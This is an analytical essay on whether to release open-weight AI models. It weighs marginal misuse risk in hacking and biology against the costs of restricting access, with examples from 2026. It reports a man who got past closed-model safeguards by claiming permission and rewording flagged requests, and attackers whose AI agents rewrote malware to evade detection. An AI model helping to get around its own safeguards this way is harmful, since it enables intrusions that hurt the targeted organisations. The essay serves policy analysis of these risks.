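The Belfer Center paper divides responsibility among developers, distributors and governments, but once a model is published, distributors and governments have much weaker controls than the developer had and may not catch the developer's mistakes. Keeping an altered model out of reach would require every large host to refuse it and every supplier of computers to refuse the customer. A developer that doesn't publish its model can contain it without anyone's cooperation, at least until someone steals it or a competitor catches up. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues finish with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack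 with AI will happen. No such attack has yet shown which mistakes matter most, so these predictions are a good way to test their account.

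## Is restricting access worth its costs?

Not publishing a model keeps it from criminals, but also from hospitals, researchers and small companies. Whether this is worthwhile depends first on marginal risk, because a release that gives criminals nothing new does little harm.

### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk:

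1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The result can be written as a difference in expected harm. If people make $N$ attempts a year, each succeeds with probability $p$, and a success does damage $D$, the marginal risk is

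$$N_1 p_1 D_1 - N_0 p_0 D_0,$$

with the open model available in the first term and absent in the second. Steps 2 and 3 supply the second term, and steps 4 and 5 the first.

Studies of misuse often fail to compare open models with the alternatives people already have. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that the gaps did not make the studies wrong but did leave them unable to show that open models had increased the danger. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations in late 2026 still include no systematic comparison with existing tools and closed models.

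### Hacking

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low. They knew of no criminal who had successfully used an open model for this, and defenders could use the same tools. They said this rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

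Much of the risk in 2026 exists without open models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, recounts an OALABS Research investigation of a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission for the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected Russian spies and affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters using Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Semafor cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks using mostly closed AI models.

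An open model that only matches Opus 4.5 therefore adds less risk than it would in a world without AI. But it also removes the provider's ability to intervene. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in its report, which no provider could have done if the operators had been running private copies.

The strongest open models should be judged by what they offer criminals beyond the closed models that criminals can use. Kimi K3 did much worse than closed models when the British and American institutes compared them, but, as TechInformed points out, the closed models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off. The versions on public sale have those safeguards on, and a criminal cannot buy the unguarded ones.

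By that measure, GLM-5.3 probably added to the risk, since it roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview, which criminals had no access to, at building browser exploits. Anthropic also reports finding no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models up to August. The marginal risk of exploit-building no longer looks low, although nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. GLM-5.3 adds less to the risk of ordinary break-ins of the kind the man in Addis Ababa carried out.

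### Biological weapons

In biology, most evidence still suggests that language models add only a little risk. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models gave people no significantly better access to the necessary information than the internet did, and they suspected that information was not the main obstacle. In the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI did not significantly help novices complete the core tasks, which is consistent with that suspicion.

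The nonprofit SecureBio later assessed the closed model Claude Opus 4.6. It rated the risk that the model would substantially enable a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. It rated the risk for novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Open models of similar general ability are now available without Anthropic's filters.

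The safeguards on closed models, the baseline for this comparison, also have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters did not cover these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The contractors presumably had no interest in weapons, but a risk assessment that assumed closed models always have working filters would have been wrong for eleven months.

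A small increase in the chance of a successful attack can still matter because $D$ is so large. Suppose that a release raises the yearly chance by one in 10,000, and that the attack would kill 10 million people. The expected result is 1,000 more deaths a year. These figures are invented, but no trial with 153 participants could detect a change that small, so a reassuring laboratory result does not rule it out.

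Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet. It also doesn't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, or count what people lose when a developer holds a model back.

### What people lose when models stay closed

The broadest statement of those losses is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter released on 24 July 2026, when the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open models. It now has more than 200 signatories, and Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered versions are hard to trace, but it argues that prohibition is the wrong response.

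Restricting access most clearly harms research. Scientists need the weights to study a model's internal activity, and much of what they know about how refusal works comes from open models. Kapoor and colleagues add that other scientists can't repeat experiments on closed models once companies retire them, and that filters rule out some studies. For example, a researcher who simulates how people behave online may need a model that will produce toxic speech.

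Open models also let organisations keep sensitive records on their own computers, and they are cheap. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which GLM-5.3 scored 60 points at $0.68 per task and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. Many businesses would accept a score three points lower to save about 70 per cent.

Events in June 2026 strengthened the argument about power. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it moved users it suspected of distillation to a weaker model without telling them. AI researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later. On 12 June the White House imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found the rule too complicated to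 apply and withdrew both products entirely. Customers abroad lost a tool they relied on and had no say in the decision. The think tank also notes that the controls followed a public clash between the government and Anthropic over military use of Claude, so they may have been partly a punishment.

A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it. But open weights reduce only some kinds of dependence. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights do much to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply most chips.

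Lambert added in Interconnects in April that people called open weights extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when GPT-4 came out in 2023, and that both alarms passed. He also argued that a country that bans open models gives up its influence over them, because the work moves elsewhere, and that the world can't rely on a single private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure. Two false alarms about weaker models are weak evidence about a model that builds working exploits. Lambert partly conceded this, saying that the risk to computer systems was far more tangible than the earlier fears and that hacking might be a red line for open release.

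Most of these benefits don't require the most dangerous models. A clinic that wants private, cheap transcription can use a model with no hacking ability, and the open letter itself refers to "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in his reply to the letter. The disagreement is about the strongest models. The arguments about independence and power are most persuasive for these models, because a country limited to weaker ones still depends on whoever controls the best.

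### Hugging Face's investigation

Supporters of open weights often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and campaigns for open models, wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that a closed model had launched the attack, safeguards had kept other closed models from helping the defence, and an open model had helped.

Hugging Face's account supports him on the investigation. It says that the safeguards on closed models blocked the work but doesn't name the models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. With GLM-5.2's help, the security team rebuilt the sequence of events, worked out which credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

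Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that GLM-5.2 also detected the attack, but Hugging Face mentions using it only for the analysis afterwards. Nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that the closed models were unable to do this work; their providers had blocked it.

A provider can fix that by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published on 10 August, introduced two levels of access for approved defenders. They would still have to send stolen passwords and attack records to an outside company, and approval doesn't help organisations that never applied or that the provider turned down. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His company advises others to prepare for an attack by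 choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves.

The incident is good evidence for that advice. It is weaker evidence for publishing the strongest models as soon as they are ready, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being some months behind the best closed models. It also does not support Ng's broader charge that part of AI safety work aims at "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies that ask for them. We can infer little about a company's motives from the fact that its filter blocked the wrong customer.

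### The case for holding back

Kapoor and colleagues rated some of the risks as low, but they accept that publishing a model is irreversible. That irreversibility is a reason to wait while the evidence remains uncertain.

Attackers also have an arithmetical advantage. Suppose that a company's systems contain 100 serious flaws and that its defenders find and fix each with a probability of 99 per cent. The chance that they fix all of them is

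$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so an attacker who can search everything has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw still open. Real companies put several layers of protection between the internet and anything valuable, which makes one flaw less useful. But agents that work through many layers patiently are exactly what the latest models provide.

In *The Defender's Window*, a post of 17 August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that restricting access gives defenders better tools than their attackers, but only for a short time. Earlier that year, OpenAI had begun to give its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders. Brockman wrote that other companies had since published open models only a few months behind, and that the next one, due at the end of August, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to GLM-5.3.

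Anthropic's September report shows how restricting access can help while the restriction lasts. The suspected Russian group had automated its operations so thoroughly that when a security product detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the program until the product no longer recognised it. Attackers normally lose time to each new detection rule, but this system shifted that burden back to the defenders. Because the group was using Claude, Anthropic could cut off its access and share what it had learned with the authorities.

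The same report shows the limits of restricting access. One attacker stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Anthropic could describe only the operations it had noticed, so the report gives little indication of how many it missed.

#### Who gains

Both camps have money at stake. Brockman's post recommends OpenAI's products by name, though he adds that competitors offer many alternatives. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, points out that Anthropic has never released an open model, and free rivals undercut its sales. On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, Meta and Mistral publish open models, and Hugging Face hosts them. All of them signed the July letter, as did Lambert's publication, Interconnects.

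Masnick recounts that OpenAI and Google signed only after coverage had focused on their absence. By signing, OpenAI publicly supported open weights while also warning about a rival's.

Hardly anyone prominent defends an outright ban. Amodei wrote on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for one. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation, both of which would slow his competitors. He concedes that testing would have to be worldwide to work, which would require China's agreement.

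### Preparing for containment to fail

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare for attacks that use AI. They warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren, who reported the call, took it to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities from malicious people. He agrees, and calls trying to do so "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to plan for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos, and to focus on securing computer systems.

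The Stimson Center similarly objects that restriction uses up money and attention that defence needs. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency responsible for protecting American infrastructure from hackers.

A government can expect containment to fail eventually and still want the few months that the present lag provides. Even the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its better point is that the value of a delay depends entirely on what defenders do with it.

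#### Flaws found and flaws fixed

What they do with it depends increasingly on repairs, because AI has made flaws easier to find than to fix. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that when Z.ai announced the model, it listed more than 2,400 flaws from 269 open-source projects, or about nine per project. The Stimson Center says that the people and systems that repair software often can't keep up with the reports they already receive.

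In his post, Brockman describes asking ChatGPT to check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and took an hour to fix them. Repair took about four times as long as discovery even though the site was simple, nobody else depended on it, and he approved the changes himself. A hospital has to test each change and find a time to restart machines that patients rely on.

If maintainers receive $a$ reports a month and complete $r$ repairs, the backlog after $t$ months grows by

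$$(a - r)\,t.$$

Suppose maintainers receive 1,000 reports of flaws a month and repair 300. The list of unrepaired flaws then grows by 4,200 in six months. Whenever reports outpace repairs, better tools for finding flaws only lengthen the list. The months before an open release would then be better spent on speeding up repairs, for example by paying maintainers or using AI to write and test the repairs.

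A patch protects only the devices that receive it. According to Anthropic, much of the real harm from hacking comes from publicly known flaws that owners have patched on only some devices. Persuading owners to install existing updates may therefore do more good than another thousand reports of new flaws. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* describes an open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other organisations warn of "a limited window" and similarly urge every organisation to raise its own security standards.

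### Why time is worth less against disease

Those months help software owners because, before the open model is released, defenders with early access may fix some of the flaws that attackers could have used it to find.

Defenders can't protect people from pathogens the way they patch software. A model might help a defender list the pathogens that an attacker would choose, but a company can't vaccinate the world against all of them in advance. For a new pathogen, the work of testing, making and distributing a vaccine can't start until somebody has identified the pathogen. Six months' warning would make little difference, because this work is what Amodei calls "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

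Society can still prepare for outbreaks of any pathogen by improving ventilation, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring waste water and building spare vaccine factories. But these measures take years to put in place, and a head start measured in months covers only the beginning of that work.

Screening DNA orders is one of the few biological defences a government could strengthen fairly quickly. Laboratories commonly buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before sending anything. Screening works equally well whether the customer took advice from a closed model, an altered open one or a textbook, so it doesn't depend on containing any model.

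Screening DNA orders has a similar containment problem, because a person refused by one supplier can try another. Screening also misses anyone who can make the DNA without a supplier, and unfamiliar sequences are harder to recognise as dangerous than known ones. But there are far fewer DNA suppliers than copies of a popular model, and regulators can inspect a supplier's premises.
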